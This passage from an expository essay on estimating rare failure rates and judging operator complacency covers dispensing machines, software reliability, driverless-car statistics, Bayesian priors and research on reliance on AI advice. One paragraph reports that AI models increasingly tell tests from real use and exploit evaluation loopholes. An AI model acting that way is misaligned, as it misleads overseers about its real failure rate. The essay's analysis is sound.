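On a five-point scale, people who had experienced a failure rated it 0.60 points less severe than people who only thought it plausible did. They were also more willing to keep delegating and thought the failure easier to notice. Mittal and colleagues relate this to the description–experience gap.

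The ratings do not show that experience made people take failures less seriously. The statistical model allowed for the possibility that some users rate everything leniently and that common kinds of failure are milder. But the same kind of failure can be mild or serious, and users are more likely to have met the mild form. For example, two users may both be rating an agent that exceeded its instructions, when one once had an agent edit the wrong paragraph and the other is imagining an agent that deletes a database.

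Selection could have the same effect. The researchers recruited people who used agents often, so anyone who had given up on agents after a disaster was unlikely to take part. The causal order might also be reversed, since people who consider a failure trivial may give their agents more freedom and so encounter it more often. To test whether experience lowers the ratings, researchers would have to randomly assign some people to encounter a failure during a task and others only to read about it.

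Even if experience does lower the ratings, it wouldn't follow that people underweight rare failures. The description–experience gap concerns how much weight people give to a probability, whereas these users rated how bad a failure would be. They may have learned from experience that they can undo the damage. One user threw away an agent's changes and redid the fix by hand, but called the failure only slightly serious. This would be a lower L in the pharmacist's formula, and if the lower figure is correct, less checking is the right response.

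People can also report only the failures they noticed. Across the 23 kinds of failure, users more often reported experiencing those that people found easy to notice, and they thought the most severe kinds were the hardest to spot. Only 1 of 14 users said that an agent had exposed private information, which may mean that such exposure is rare or that users don't notice it.

People forget many of the failures they notice. Before showing any scenarios, Mittal and colleagues asked the 73 users to describe a time when an agent had let them down, and only 36 described a specific failure of the relevant kind. How often users mentioned a kind of failure was unrelated to how many later recognized it from a scenario. Of the 16 people who rated excessive flattery or apology, 13 had experienced it, but none of the 73 had mentioned it unprompted.

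## Failure rates from tests, pooled records and published evaluations

The pharmacist can get help working out her machine's failure rate. The maker could test it before selling it, and hundreds of other pharmacies may own the same model. To show by her own checks that the machine miscounts fewer than 1 bottle in 1,000, she would have to open 3,000 bottles at a cost of $6,000. If 1,000 pharmacies shared their records, each would have to open only three. If each pharmacy opened 50 bottles a day, it would take her 2.4 years to open 30,000 on her own, but the group could do it in less than a day.

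Even if an operator cannot learn a rare failure rate from her own experience, someone else may be able to learn it and tell her. Whether that justifies a benchmark based on the true rate depends on how rare the failure is and how closely the machines and cases in the pooled records resemble hers.

### Where testing before use runs out

A common requirement for civil airliners is less than one catastrophic failure per billion hours of operation. This is less excessive than it sounds. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) point out in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that at this rate a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would still have about a 10% chance of one such failure in 30 years, and that each aircraft has many critical systems.

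In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli of NASA calculated how long it would take to confirm a rate like this by running the software until it failed. Their example system, with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight, would fail about once in 10 billion hours. A tester with one copy would wait an average of 1.14 million years for the first failure. With 10,000 copies running at once, the average wait would still be 114 years, and a single failure would give only a very rough estimate of the rate.

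Fixing faults makes software more reliable, but reaching the target failure rate this way still takes too long. Butler and Finelli used data on a program whose chance of failing on any one input fell from 98% after the first fix to 0.08% after the sixth. If this trend continued, testers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and finding the 23rd alone would take about 340,000 years. Littlewood and Strigini explain that faults that cause frequent failures show up early, so each later fault takes longer to find and fixing it improves reliability less. In data on some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running.

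Littlewood and Strigini also asked what a tester can conclude from software that has never failed. Suppose it has run for t₀ hours without a failure, its failure rate is constant, and the tester had no opinion about that rate beforehand. The chance that it will run for another t hours without failing is then

t₀/(t₀ + t).

After 1,000 hours without a failure, the software has a 50% chance of running another 1,000 hours without one and a 10% chance of running another 9,000. A tester who wants a 50% chance of another billion failure-free hours must first observe a billion. Someone who already has good reason to trust the software needs fewer, but then most of her confidence comes from that reason rather than the test.

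Testing is more promising when a system handles few cases in use and a tester can run it quickly. If a system receives one input an hour and each test takes a tenth of a second, Butler and Finelli's 1.14 million years fall to 32 years. At one input a day, they fall to 16 months. But someone also has to check whether each output is correct, which often takes longer than producing it.

Faster computers have since made much longer simulated tests affordable. Littlewood and Strigini (2011) returned to the subject in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* and noted that longer tests make other doubts more important, such as whether the testing equipment and the method of judging results are completely trustworthy. They also corrected readers who thought they had set a fixed limit, often 1 failure in 10,000 or 100,000 uses. They had meant that the limit depends on the system, the evidence available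 and how much testing someone can pay for.

Testing can show whether a dispensing machine's counts are worth checking. If the machine fills a bottle every 20 seconds and an accurate scale recounts each one, the maker can test 30,000 bottles in a week. If all the counts are right, the rule of three puts the miscount rate below 1 in 10,000, a tenth of the pharmacist's break-even rate. Enough testing is impossible when a failure costs hundreds of millions of times as much as a check, because the number of failure-free tests needed to show that checking is not worthwhile grows in proportion to that ratio.

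### What a driverless fleet can measure

Once a product is in use, its users generate far more evidence than its makers could. Self-driving cars are the best-documented example, because people notice crashes and companies can count miles. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Kalra and Paddock calculated how far such cars would have to travel before anyone could compare them with human drivers. In 2013, American drivers had 1.09 deaths, 77 reported injuries and 190 reported crashes per 100 million miles.

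| What the driving has to show | Miles needed for deaths | Miles needed for reported injuries | Miles needed for reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| No failures, so a rate at or below the human one | 275 million | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| A rate equal to the human one, measured to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| A rate 20% below the human one | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

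The first row applies the rule of three to miles instead of bottles. The second follows from the relative error, which is about 1/√k after k failures. An estimate good to within 20%, at 95% confidence, needs (1.96/0.2)² or about 96 deaths, which at the human rate would occur over 8.8 billion miles. The third row allows for an 80% chance of detecting the improvement. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about 500 years to cover 11 billion miles, and Google's test cars had driven 1.3 million miles at that time.

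Google's project became Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities and publishes their mileage and crashes. By the end of June 2026 its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. Their rate of crashes with a reported injury was 0.67 per million miles, compared with 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas. Waymo's rate is based on about 180 crashes, enough to estimate it to within about 15%.

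Serious injuries are harder to measure. Waymo reports 55 fewer crashes with a serious injury or death than human drivers would have had, a 95% reduction. That implies about three such crashes, compared with 58 for human drivers. A count of three is compatible with a true rate anywhere from a fifth to three times the observed rate, but even the top of that range is far below the human benchmark. Researchers can therefore establish that a fleet is much safer than human drivers before they can measure its crash rate precisely. This is why Kalra and Paddock's largest figures, which are for a 20% improvement, do not apply to a 95% one.

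There is still too little data to tell whether Waymo's cars have fewer fatal crashes than human drivers. Waymo's summary counts deaths together with serious injuries. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a study from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, looked for fatal crashes separately and found none in the 50 million driverless miles that Waymo's cars covered up to the end of 2024. Human-driven vehicles on similar roads were in 4,895 fatal crashes over 222 billion miles, or about 1.1 per 50 million miles. A fleet with the same rate would have had a 33% chance of no fatal crashes over the distance Waymo's cars covered.

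Teoh and colleagues also show that a pooled record may include too little data to judge one city. Overall, Waymo's cars had 68% fewer crashes per mile of the kind people would normally report to police than human drivers did. The rate was 76% lower in Phoenix, 35% lower in San Francisco and 3% higher in Austin. But the Austin figure comes from two crashes, and is compatible with anything from about an eighth of the human rate to nearly four times it. By June 2026 Waymo had driven 21 million miles there, and it reports 84% fewer injury crashes than the local human benchmark. The two studies count different kinds of crash, but the later one covers enough driving to support some conclusion about Austin.

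The comparison with human drivers also depends on how researchers calculate the human rate. For San Francisco, Teoh and colleagues put it at 1.27 injury crashes per million miles, while Waymo uses 6.71. Waymo corrects for crashes that drivers never report, which raises its figure by about half. Most of the remaining difference probably arises because Waymo gives more weight to the parts of the city where its cars drive most. Someone deciding how closely to supervise a system needs the system's own failure rate, and she can work that out from a claim like "90% better than people" only if she knows which drivers and streets the human rate covers.

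Software updates raise a similar problem, because a long record mixes old versions with new ones. A large fleet can at least collect new evidence quickly. Since the end of 2024, Waymo's cars have averaged about 12 million driverless miles a month. Over that distance, human drivers would have about 46 injury crashes by Waymo's benchmark, and its cars have had about 8. One month with a new version would show that the cars had kept most of their advantage over human drivers. It would not reveal a rise from 8 crashes to 10, because monthly counts vary by more than that by chance.

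Calculating a failure rate requires records of both the failures and the total cases. American regulators require companies to report crashes of automated vehicles, but no national rule requires them to report mileage. Teoh and colleagues found 41 crashes of Cruise's driverless cars that were serious enough for a police report, but could not calculate a rate because they had no usable mileage data. Counting the crashes was also difficult, because the federal database had 1,692 records for 977 separate incidents. The researchers judged 78% of the crashes they kept too minor for a reasonable person to report.

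Pooled records miss silent failures. If 1,000 pharmacies know exactly how many bottles their machines have filled but nobody opens any, they don't know how many were filled incorrectly. If pharmacists do open some, the pooled record is still biased if they mostly choose bottles that already look wrong.

### Estimating rare errors in AI systems

Developers can run a language model on thousands of test questions in an afternoon, so the hard part is usually judging the answers, not waiting for them. Suppose a company wants to know how often its chatbot gives a wrong dose when people ask about medicines, and the rate is about 1 in 10,000. Pharmacists would have to mark 10,000 randomly chosen answers to find one error, on average.

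Survey statisticians have a standard remedy, stratified sampling, which means dividing the cases into groups and testing the risky group more heavily. The company takes a large sample of real questions and uses software to flag those that look dangerous, such as questions about infants or combinations of drugs. Suppose the software flags 1% of them. Pharmacists then mark 5,000 answers to flagged questions and 5,000 answers to the rest, and find 40 errors among the flagged answers, a rate of 0.8%, and none among the others. Flagged questions therefore contribute 0.01 × 0.8%, or 8 errors per 100,000 questions overall. With 40 errors, the 95% margin is about 31% either way, so the contribution lies between roughly 5.5 and 10.5 per 100,000.

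The same 10,000 marked answers now give a fair estimate instead of a nearly useless result, but only for the errors the company knew where to look for. Pharmacists found no errors in the 5,000 unflagged answers they marked. By the rule of three, unflagged questions could still contribute up to 59 errors per 100,000 questions, seven times as many as the flagged group contributes. To lower that bound to 8 per 100,000, pharmacists would have to mark about 37,000 unflagged answers without finding an error.

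The company could have another model mark the answers. If that model wrongly fails 1 correct answer in 1,000, then in a million answers it will raise about 1,000 false alarms alongside at most 100 real errors. Pharmacists would then need to check at most about 1,100 answers instead of a million. But the marking model may also miss real errors, which would make the count too low by an unknown amount. Littlewood and Strigini's doubt about the method of judging results applies here too.

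Unlike dispensing machines, language models may behave differently when they are being tested. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) says it has become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use and to exploit loopholes in evaluations. If a model behaves better in tests than in use, passing any number of tests doesn't justify a low estimate of its failure rate in use. More test questions of the same kind would narrow the margin of error, but the estimate would still be too low.

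Even when error rates are high enough to measure easily, users may not know which one applies to them. Suppose a charity asks four chatbots the same questions about how to vote and finds that 15% of the answers are wrong. If the separate rates are 2%, 8%, 20% and 30%, the average describes none of the four well. A single chatbot's rate can also mislead. If the charity tested the chatbot through a developer interface, the test may have bypassed safeguards that apply on the public website. If the company has since changed the model, the rate describes an older version.

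### When the published average is not the operator's rate

Suppose clinics use an AI system to summarize letters about their patients, and its developer has measured an error rate of 1% on a large, representative sample. Nine letters in ten are of common kinds, and the system gets 0.1% of these wrong. The remaining tenth are unusual, and it gets 9.1% of those wrong. The average is 0.9 × 0.1% + 0.1 × 9.1% = 1%.

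If checking a summary costs $2 and an uncaught error costs $100, checking saves money only when more than 2% of summaries contain errors. A clinic clerk who relies on an average error rate of 1% will check nothing, and errors in 1,000 letters will cost the clinic about $1,000. If most of those errors are in 100 unusual letters, and she checks only those and catches every error in them, the total falls to $290, which is $200 for checking and about $90 for errors in the other letters.

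The average misleads a specialist clinic even more. If all its letters are of the unusual kind, each unchecked summary has an expected loss of $9.10, and the clerk should check every one. The developer's 1% is correct and she has read it correctly, but it describes a mixture of letters, and she receives only the unusual kind. Littlewood and Strigini made the same point about operating systems, whose reliability varied greatly between sites. They knew of no way to use a program's failures in one environment to predict its reliability in another.

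However, this clerk could discover the problem herself. If she checked 50 summaries, she would expect to find about five errors and would have a 99% chance of finding at least one. An operator's own checks are weak evidence that her failure rate is as low as the published one, but they can quickly show that it is far higher. They would help much less if the published rate were 1 in 100,000 and hers were 1 in 10,000.

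To judge how far the record of earlier products counts for a new version or model, Littlewood and Strigini treat each earlier product as a trial of the maker's methods. If all n of them met the standard, and nobody had an opinion beforehand, the chance that the next one will meet it is (n + 1)/(n + 2). After eight good dispensing machines, the ninth has a 90% chance of being good. The pharmacist in an earlier example gave her machine the same chance of being sound, and the remaining 10% was enough to justify opening every bottle. Littlewood and Strigini consider even this kind of calculation optimistic, because a new product may be less like the old ones than it seems.

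### What the operator has to be told

An institution can therefore know some failure rates that no individual operator could learn. A manufacturer can measure a miscount rate of 1 in 10,000, and the owner of a large fleet can measure its rate of injury crashes. But a rate of one failure in a billion hours is too low to establish with any feasible test or a fleet of the present size. An operator can use a rate that an institution knows only if she receives it in a form she can apply to her own cases.

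A notice that the machine is "99.99% accurate" would not be enough. Suppose instead that the pharmacist receives a notice that 400 pharmacies opened 200,000 randomly chosen bottles from machines with her software version and found 24 miscounts. Twenty of these were among the 4,000 bottles of tablets that tend to stick together. She can work out that the machine miscounts about 1 bottle in 200 of the sticky tablets and 1 in 49,000 of the others. Her break-even rate lies between those two rates, which she could not have learned from the average of about 1 in 8,300.

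The notice works because it gives both the number of bottles people opened and the number of miscounts, so she can see that the second rate rests on only four. It also describes how the pharmacies chose the bottles and which software the machines were running. It should list what the count left out, since a pharmacist who thinks it covers bottles containing the wrong drug would trust the machine too much. When the maker changes the software, it needs to tell her that the old figures may no longer hold, even if it has no new ones yet.

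## Benchmarks based on what the operator could know

Suppose the pharmacist has received no such notice. She has opened 600 bottles, found every count correct and stopped opening them. An evidence-based benchmark, unlike a true-rate benchmark, compares her with someone who reasons correctly from those 600 bottles alone.

To compute an evidence-based benchmark, a researcher starts with a prior, which assigns a probability to each possible failure rate before anyone observes a case. She then uses Bayes' rule to update the prior on the cases the operator saw, which shifts probability toward the failure rates that make those cases more likely. Finally, she puts the mean of the updated distribution into the cost rule as if it were a known failure rate.

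The arithmetic is simple if the prior is a beta distribution, a curve over the rates from 0 to 1 whose shape depends on two numbers, a and b. Its mean is a/(a + b). After k failures in n checked cases, the distribution is still a beta distribution, and its mean is

(a + k)/(a + b + n).

The prior therefore works like a record of *a* + *b* earlier cases, including *a* failures, and the operator adds her own cases to it. Winkler and colleagues used this method for the baby who tested positive. They set *a* at 1 and *b* at 999, as if the test had already given one false positive in 1,000 healthy babies. After about 13,000 correct negatives, their estimate of the false-positive rate was 1 in 14,000.

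The same formula can include pooled records. If all machines of one type were equally reliable, 24 miscounts in 200,000 bottles would set a to 24 and a + b to 200,000, and the pharmacist's own 600 bottles would hardly change the estimate. Choosing a prior is much harder when she has no such records.

### Two priors for someone who knows nothing

Statisticians have proposed several priors to represent ignorance. The uniform prior, with a and b both equal to 1, treats every failure rate between 0 and 1 as equally plausible. Pierre-Simon Laplace applied it to whether the sun will rise tomorrow. According to *On Universal Prediction and Bayesian Confirmation* (2007), he believed the sun had risen for 5,000 years, or 1,826,213 days, so the prior gives a chance of 1 in 1,826,215 that it will not rise. Jeffreys' prior sets a and b to one half, and Haldane's prior is the limit as both approach zero.

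The table applies all three to the pharmacist's 600 correct bottles. A check still costs $2 and a miscount costs $2,000, so her break-even rate is still 1 in 1,000.

| Prior | a and b | Estimated failure rate | Expected loss per unopened bottle | Correct bottles needed before stopping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 1 and 1 | 1/602 | $3.32 | about 1,000 |
| Jeffreys | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.5/601, or 1 in 1,202 | $1.66 | about 500 |
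| Haldane | near 0 | near 0 | near $0 | 1 |

The pharmacist should open the next bottle under the uniform prior but leave it shut under Jeffreys' prior. Both calculations use the same evidence and costs, and both priors are standard ways of representing ignorance.

The *Tutorial for Bayesian forensic likelihood ratio* (2013) explains that each of the three priors is flat on a different scale. The uniform prior is flat on the failure rate itself, while Haldane's is flat on the logarithm of the odds, which suits someone who thinks in multiples such as 1 in 100 and 1 in 1,000. A prior that is flat on one scale is not flat on another. Before the pharmacist opens a bottle, the uniform prior gives a 0.1% chance that her machine's failure rate is below break-even, and Jeffreys' prior gives a 2% chance. Both imply that she should expect half her bottles to be wrong, which nobody who had just bought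 a dispensing machine would believe.

These differences would hardly matter if she had seen many failures. With 50 miscounts, the numerator would be 51 under one prior and 50.5 under the other. But after a run with no failures, the numerator equals a, so doubling a nearly doubles the estimate, however long the run. Winkler and colleagues concluded that priors of this kind are not really uninformative when nobody has seen a failure.

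Agreement with the rule of three is a weak reason to prefer a prior for estimating the mean, because the rule is for upper bounds. In *The Rule of Three, its Variants and Extensions* (2009), Tuyl, Gerlach and Mengersen show that among the common priors for ignorance, only the uniform prior and one due to Arnold Zellner agree with the rule. After 600 correct bottles, the rule gives an upper bound of 1 in 200, while the corresponding bound under Jeffreys' prior is about 1 in 313.

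Suppose the machine actually miscounts 1 bottle in 300. Each unopened bottle then carries an expected loss of $6.67, so the pharmacist is complacent by a true-rate benchmark. Yet such a machine would fill 600 bottles in a row correctly about 13.5% of the time. If the researcher used Jeffreys' prior, she would conclude that the pharmacist had stopped at a reasonable point and been unlucky. If she used the uniform prior, she would call the pharmacist complacent for stopping about 400 bottles too early. Her verdict under each prior would be the same if the machine miscounted 1 bottle in 20,000, because an evidence-based verdict doesn't depend on the true rate.

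The verdict depends on how the machine fails. If bad calibrations spoil whole lots of 50, as in the earlier example, her 600 bottles count as only 12 cases, and even under Jeffreys' prior the estimate would be 0.5/13, or 1 in 26. A researcher therefore has to specify how the machine fails, as well as the prior, before judging how much evidence 600 correct bottles provide.

### Checking in order to learn

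So far the pharmacist has treated each bottle as if it were her last. She opens it if the likely benefit for that bottle justifies the check, and ignores what she could learn from it about later bottles. When failures are silent, she can learn only by checking, so she should keep checking even when the benefit for the current bottle alone no longer justifies it.

Take Jeffreys' prior, under which she could stop after 600 correct bottles. One more check costs $2 and prevents an expected loss of $1.66, so on that bottle alone she loses 34 cents. But there is a 1 in 1,202 chance that the bottle is wrong. If it is, her estimate rises to 1.5/602, or about 1 in 401, and every later bottle carries an expected loss of $4.98 if she leaves it shut. By opening it she would save $2.98. With M bottles still to come, the chance to learn is therefore worth

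2.98 × M/1,202

dollars, which is more than 34 cents once M exceeds about 135. Unless she is about to replace the machine, she should open the next bottle.

The gain from a longer trial can be large. Suppose she has 10,000 bottles still to fill. If she stops checking now, she can expect to lose about $16,600 to miscounts. She could instead open another 400 bottles for $800 and then decide. After n correct bottles, Jeffreys' prior gives a chance of about √(n/(n + m)) that the next m will be correct too, which here is 77%. If they are, her estimate of the miscount rate falls to about 1 in 2,000, she stops checking, and she can expect to lose $9,600 on the remaining 9,600 bottles. In the other 23% of cases, she finds at least one miscount and opens all the rest for $19,200. The average total, including the $800, is about $12,600, which is $4,000 less than if she had stopped at 600 bottles.

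This reasoning makes the benchmark stricter. Under Jeffreys' prior, a pharmacist who considers one bottle at a time stops checking after about 500 correct ones. If she still has 10,000 to fill, she should keep checking until at least 1,290.

Statisticians studied this problem in factory inspection long before anyone applied it to operators. Chernoff and Ray (1965), in *A Bayes Sequential Sampling Inspection Plan*, considered a batch of items with an unknown defect rate. Their plan sets how many items an inspector must check before she may stop, and that number rises with the number of defects she has found. In the pharmacist's simpler rule, which ignores learning, each miscount adds 1,000 bottles to the number she must open.

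In *Sequential Models for Clinical Trials* (1967), Chernoff pointed out that the same mathematics describes a doctor testing a new drug against a standard one and a gambler at a slot machine with an unknown payout. The gambler learns about the machine only by playing, so he should not quit too readily after early losses. In Chernoff's approximate solution, a gambler who has used 1% of his possible plays should stop only on evidence that would be significant at the 2% level. Halfway through, evidence at the 29% level is enough, because he has fewer plays left in which to use what he learns. The approximation is poor for very rare events, so these levels do not apply directly to the pharmacist. Chernoff also found that the total number of plays matters mainly through its logarithm, which helps an operator who can only guess how long she will keep her machine.

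Computer scientists call this kind of feedback "apple tasting", because a buyer learns whether an apple is good only by eating it. David Helmbold and colleagues introduced the model in 2000. In *Self-Directed Apple Tasting*, Devale, Phillips and Ramaswami (2026) also let the learner choose which item to try next, as a company chooses whom to interview after reading all its applications. The pharmacist, too, can open the bottles of sticky tablets first if she suspects that the machine handles them badly, although she will learn less from them about the other bottles.

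The extra reason to check disappears if the operator would learn of every failure without checking. To include the value of learning, a researcher therefore needs to know how many failures the operator would have learned of anyway and how many more cases the operator expected to handle.

### Ideal users who know the true probabilities

Research on people who take advice from AI systems has its own version of the optimal operator, and most of it assumes that this ideal user knows much more than a real one. In *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024), a person makes a judgement, sees the AI's recommendation and chooses between the two. Reliance is the share of disagreements in which the person follows the AI. The benchmark is a rational user who sees the same recommendations and knows the probabilities that connect them with the truth.

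Researchers estimate those probabilities from the experiment itself. In an example from Guo and colleagues, 200 participants each predict whether 20 defendants will be arrested again. The ideal user's knowledge comes from all 4,000 observations, including the outcomes, whereas each participant works through only 20 cases.

The framework divides a user's shortfall into the loss from following the AI too often or too rarely and the loss from following it in the wrong cases. Guo and colleagues applied it to an earlier experiment in which people answered law-school admission questions with AI help. Participants followed the AI more often than the ideal user would have, but this caused little loss. Most of their loss came from accepting its answers to the wrong questions.

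Guo and colleagues' benchmark is an upper limit on what any user could achieve. It is useful to a system designer because it shows how much users could gain from better information about when the AI errs. It is less useful for deciding whether the participants reasoned badly, because a person can fall short of it without making a mistake. If nobody had told the participants which questions the AI tended to get wrong, they might have done as well as their evidence allowed. Guo and colleagues recognize that a user's false beliefs about an AI's accuracy may come from a lack of information, and they suggest reporting the accuracy to users.

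The review *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) argues that a definition of appropriate reliance "must account for the limited information available to the decision-maker". It then describes the ideal user in this framework as having "oracle access" to the relevant probabilities. The two are hard to combine because real decision-makers don't have that access.

Later work has kept the assumption. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) defines the benefit of AI advice as what a perfectly rational user would gain from it, minus a penalty for using it imperfectly. The rational user knows how the truth, the AI's advice and her own information vary together. The imperfect user treats the advice as independent of what she already knows, even when both rest on the same evidence. For example, a doctor who doesn't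 realize that the AI has used a patient's test results may count them twice. The penalty would be the same whether the hospital had told her and she forgot, or had never told her.

*When Should a Human Take Back Control?* (Yan, Roze and colleagues, 2026) assumes less in its model of delegation to AI agents. A supervisor can let an agent work alone or take over and check its work, and one error makes further errors more likely. The supervisor's policy infers the risk from recent incidents, without using the agent's true error rate at each moment. But the model assumes that the supervisor promptly learns the time and type of each incident and knows all the costs. The researchers also trained the policy in a simulator where they had fixed the underlying error rates and the effect of one error on the next.

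Under these conditions, the learned policy lost little by not seeing the current error rate. When the agent started in charge, an approximate benchmark with full information improved on leaving it in charge throughout, and the learned policy achieved 93% of that improvement. The simulator served as a prior, and in these tests it was exactly correct. The pharmacist lacks a correct prior and does not learn promptly of every miscount. Yan and colleagues did not model delays in detection, which they note could let incidents build up and make sustained supervision more valuable.

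### Advice from a source whose workings are unknown

*Learning from an Unknown DGP* (Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid, 2026) reports an experiment on how people respond to advice when nobody has told them how reliable its source is. ("DGP" stands for data-generating process, here the way the AI arrives at its advice.) In each of 160 rounds, 377 participants in the United States looked at a photograph of a face and stated the probability that the person was over 21. An AI assistant then said whether the person was more likely over or under 21, and participants could revise their answer. The experiment produced 60,252 pairs of answers, one given before the advice and one after.

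About half the participants were told nothing about the AI's accuracy. The others read that it was right about 76% of the time, and that it correctly identified 83% of the people over 21 and 70% of those under 21. This information made their later estimates of the AI's accuracy somewhat better, but it hardly changed how they used the advice. Across both groups, participants kept their first answer 78.6% of the time.

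One way to judge these responses is to compare them with Bayes' rule. Suppose a participant thinks there is a 45% chance that someone is over 21, and the AI then says "over 21". If the AI's errors are unrelated to what she noticed in the photograph, the published accuracy rates imply that she should move to 69%. Participants who started between 40% and 50% and received this advice moved by only about 8 percentage points on average. On that assumption, they seem to have given the AI far too little weight.

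But the AI was looking at the same photograph. If the features that made the participant unsure also tend to mislead the AI, she learns less from its advice and may be right to stay close to 45%. To know how far to move, she would need to know how often the AI says "over 21" about people of each age who look like this one, and she can't get that from overall accuracy rates. Kovach and colleagues conclude that when a source's workings are unknown, no single Bayesian benchmark exists without further assumptions about what the person believes. Given suitable beliefs about the AI, Bayes' rule can justify any revision unless the person starts at exactly 0% or 100%.

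The beliefs needed to justify a revision can still be far-fetched. Participants who had given at most a 10% chance that someone was over 21 raised their estimate to 32% on average when the AI disagreed. Given the published rates, and assuming the AI's errors were unrelated to the participants' errors, none of them should have gone above 24%. Defending the larger shift requires assuming that the AI was unusually reliable on the very photographs where people were most confident that the person was not over 21. Bayes' rule alone rules out only a move away from complete certainty, and even that is hard to detect, because someone who sets a slider to 0% may mean 1%.

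The experiment did not involve decisions about checking, and the pharmacist's evidence is easier to interpret than an AI's opinion of a face. Still, interpreting her 600 correct bottles requires an assumption about how miscounts arise. Kovach and colleagues assumed that the AI's errors were unrelated to the participant's own view, which gave them testable predictions, and they openly acknowledged that this was an assumption.

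### Can a prior excuse anyone?

A researcher who may choose any prior can reach any verdict. If she sets a and b both at 0.001, the estimated failure rate after one correct bottle is 0.001/1.002, which is just below break-even, so the pharmacist may stop checking. If she sets both at 10, the pharmacist would have to open 9,980 correct bottles first. Almost any pharmacist who stops checking would therefore be justified under the first prior but not under the second. A defender of true-rate benchmarks could reply that the researcher at least does not get to choose the true rate.

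One remedy is for the researcher to fix the prior before looking at how the operator behaved. The two pharmacists with faulty machines (1 miscount in 500 instead of the advertised 1 in 10,000) both stopped checking after 1,000 bottles, when one had found no miscounts and the other had found two. Suppose the researcher assumes that 5% of these machines have this fault and that the rest perform as advertised. The estimated miscount rate is then about 1 in 8,700 for the pharmacist who found nothing and 1 in 650 for her colleague. By this benchmark, the first pharmacist was unlucky and only her colleague was complacent.

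If the researcher instead assumes that only 1% of the machines are faulty, the colleague's estimate is about 1 in 1,200 and she is excused too. Both assumptions are believable. Committing to one before hearing the colleague's story would keep the researcher from choosing out of sympathy, but it would not make the chosen figure correct, and two honest researchers could still commit to different figures.

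A better-founded prior would come from the record of comparable machines. The researcher would need to know both their average failure rate and how much the rate varies between machines. Suppose the previous model miscounted 1 bottle in 500 on average. If the standard deviation of the failure rate across machines was equal to the mean, the matching prior has a = 1 and b = 499. After 600 correct bottles the estimate is 1 in 1,100, and the pharmacist may stop checking. If the standard deviation was only 45% of the mean, a is about 5 and b about 2,495. The estimate is then 1 in 620, and she should continue, because her own clean run lowers the estimate less when the machines are more alike.

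Winkler and colleagues show how to build such a prior from judgement when there is no data on the spread. For the new contrast agent, they set the mean at the old agent's rate of 15 in 10,000 and assumed a 95% chance that the new rate was less than five times the old one. The beta distribution that fits has parameters a = 0.042 and b = 27.96. After 167 patients without a reaction, the estimate falls to about 2 in 10,000.

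That is a sevenfold drop, on a record that the old agent would also have produced 78% of the time. The drop is so large because a beta distribution with so small an a gives about a two-thirds chance that the new agent causes fewer than one reaction in a million patients. Few doctors would agree to that, even if they accepted both judgements that went into the prior. A researcher who builds a prior from one or two plausible figures should therefore also check how much probability it gives to very low rates, since that largely determines how quickly a clean run will count as reassuring.

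The operator must also have been able to consult the comparable record. If the manufacturer did not share its figures on the previous model, a prior based on them would judge the pharmacist by facts she had no access to, which was the original objection to using the true rate. If the figures were in a manual she never opened, using them is fairer, but then her failure was not reading the manual.

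If no single prior is clearly right, a researcher can report the verdict under several. Byun and Wilder (2026), in *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, take a similar approach to advice from AI. Their decision-maker doesn't know how closely the AI's predictions follow the truth, so she considers a range of possibilities. She uses the AI only if some way of using it would leave her better off than ignoring it in at least one of those possibilities and worse off in none.

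If she knew the true relationship, she should use any advice that added something to her own information. If she doesn't know it, she can much more easily be sure of gaining when the AI tends to err in the opposite direction from her. If they tend to make the same errors, the AI has to be more accurate, or her own judgement worse, before she can be sure of any gain. Byun and Wilder found that people and language models did tend to make the same errors in forecasting and social-science data. A user who ignores a helpful AI could therefore fall well short of Guo and colleagues' benchmark without being irrational.

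For the pharmacist who knows nothing about her machine, the uniform prior and Jeffreys' prior agree over most of the range. If she stops checking before 500 correct bottles, she is complacent under both, even without counting the value of learning. If she stops after 1,000, she is complacent under neither, unless the researcher counts that value. At 600 the answer depends on the prior, and the researcher should say that the evidence does not settle whether the pharmacist was complacent. The researcher can add that stopping loses $1.32 a bottle if the uniform prior is right, and continuing loses 34 cents a bottle if Jeffreys' prior is right.

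The researcher must still decide which priors to include. Haldane's prior implies complete trust in a machine after one correct bottle, so if she included it, nobody who had opened one would be complacent under every prior on her list. She has good reason to leave it out, because no sensible buyer would trust a machine completely on that evidence. But that is a judgement about dispensing machines, and she would have to defend it to anyone she called complacent.

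## Benchmarks that do not need a known failure rate

A researcher who does not want to defend a prior can look for a benchmark that does not need an estimate of the failure rate. Human-factors researchers have required operators to check everything, and have also measured the harm from poor monitoring in a way that removes the failure rate from the calculation. Decision theory has rules for people who know only a range of possible rates. A researcher can also start from what the operator did and ask which failure rates would have made it sensible.

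### Checking everything

In *Misuse of automated decision aids*, Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008) judged operators by a standard that uses no failure rate. Their 24 participants ran a simulated process-control system with an automated aid that diagnosed faults and recommended repairs. The researchers recorded how much information each participant looked at before accepting a diagnosis. They counted participants as complacent if they looked at less than they needed to verify the diagnosis.

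During training, some participants saw two wrong diagnoses in ten, while the others were only told that the aid might fail. Those who had seen wrong diagnoses later verified the aid's advice more thoroughly, but neither group verified it fully. When the aid gave a wrong diagnosis in the test, 21% of participants followed it, and they tended to be those who verified least.

*Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, by Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, reports a companion experiment from the same laboratory, published in the same year. Engineering students supervised the life-support system of a simulated spacecraft. To see a tank level or a flow rate, they had to click on a field, which then showed the reading for ten seconds, so the computer recorded every reading they looked at. For each diagnosis, the researchers listed the readings needed to confirm it. A participant's score was the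 share of those readings she had looked at before ordering the repair.

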